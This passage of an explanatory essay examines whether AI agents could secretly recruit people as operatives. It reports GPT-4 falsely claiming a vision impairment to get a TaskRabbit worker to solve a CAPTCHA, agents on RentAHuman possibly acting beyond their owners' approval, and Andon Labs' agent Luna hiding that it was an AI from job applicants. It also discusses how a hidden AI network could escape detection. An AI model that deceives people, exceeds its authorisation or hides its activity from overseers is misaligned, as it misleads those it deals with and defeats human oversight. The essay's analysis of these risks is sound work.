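OpenAI published an early example in March 2023, in the results of a safety test on GPT-4. The model asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. He was briefly an unwitting operative in the series' sense, but researchers had chosen the goal, set up the test and relayed the messages.

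Mehta and Deshkumar looked on RentAHuman for agents acting beyond what their owners had approved, and describe such behaviour as only "partially observed". Their evidence comes from two accounts. "Cursor Agent" was apparently a coding assistant that had posted parts of a larger job, and "Clawdia" requested an urgent delivery. The timing of the posts suggests automation, but the researchers can't rule out a person behind either account. Even if both accounts acted without human direction, hiring a courier is much less than recruiting a force of operatives.

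A hidden network would be hard to find, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence against one than it would be for something conspicuous. RentAHuman's labels would not help, because they marked every listing from a software connection as human. However, an AI that secretly employs people needs money and someone who can receive it. It also has to run on computers whose owner may keep records of what it does. Samaritan avoided these problems because its owners had given it power over themselves, and it controlled most of the records that might have exposed it.

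Relying on AI agents to be as incompetent as Luna and Mona would be unwise. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, and its forgetting its own attendance policy is little evidence of what a better agent could manage. Andon Labs takes the possibility seriously, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists power-seeking and deception among the behaviours the company watches for in its vending machines. The deception that later attracted attention in its shop was that Luna did not disclose that it was an AI when it interviewed job applicants. The public knows about this because Andon Labs was monitoring Luna.
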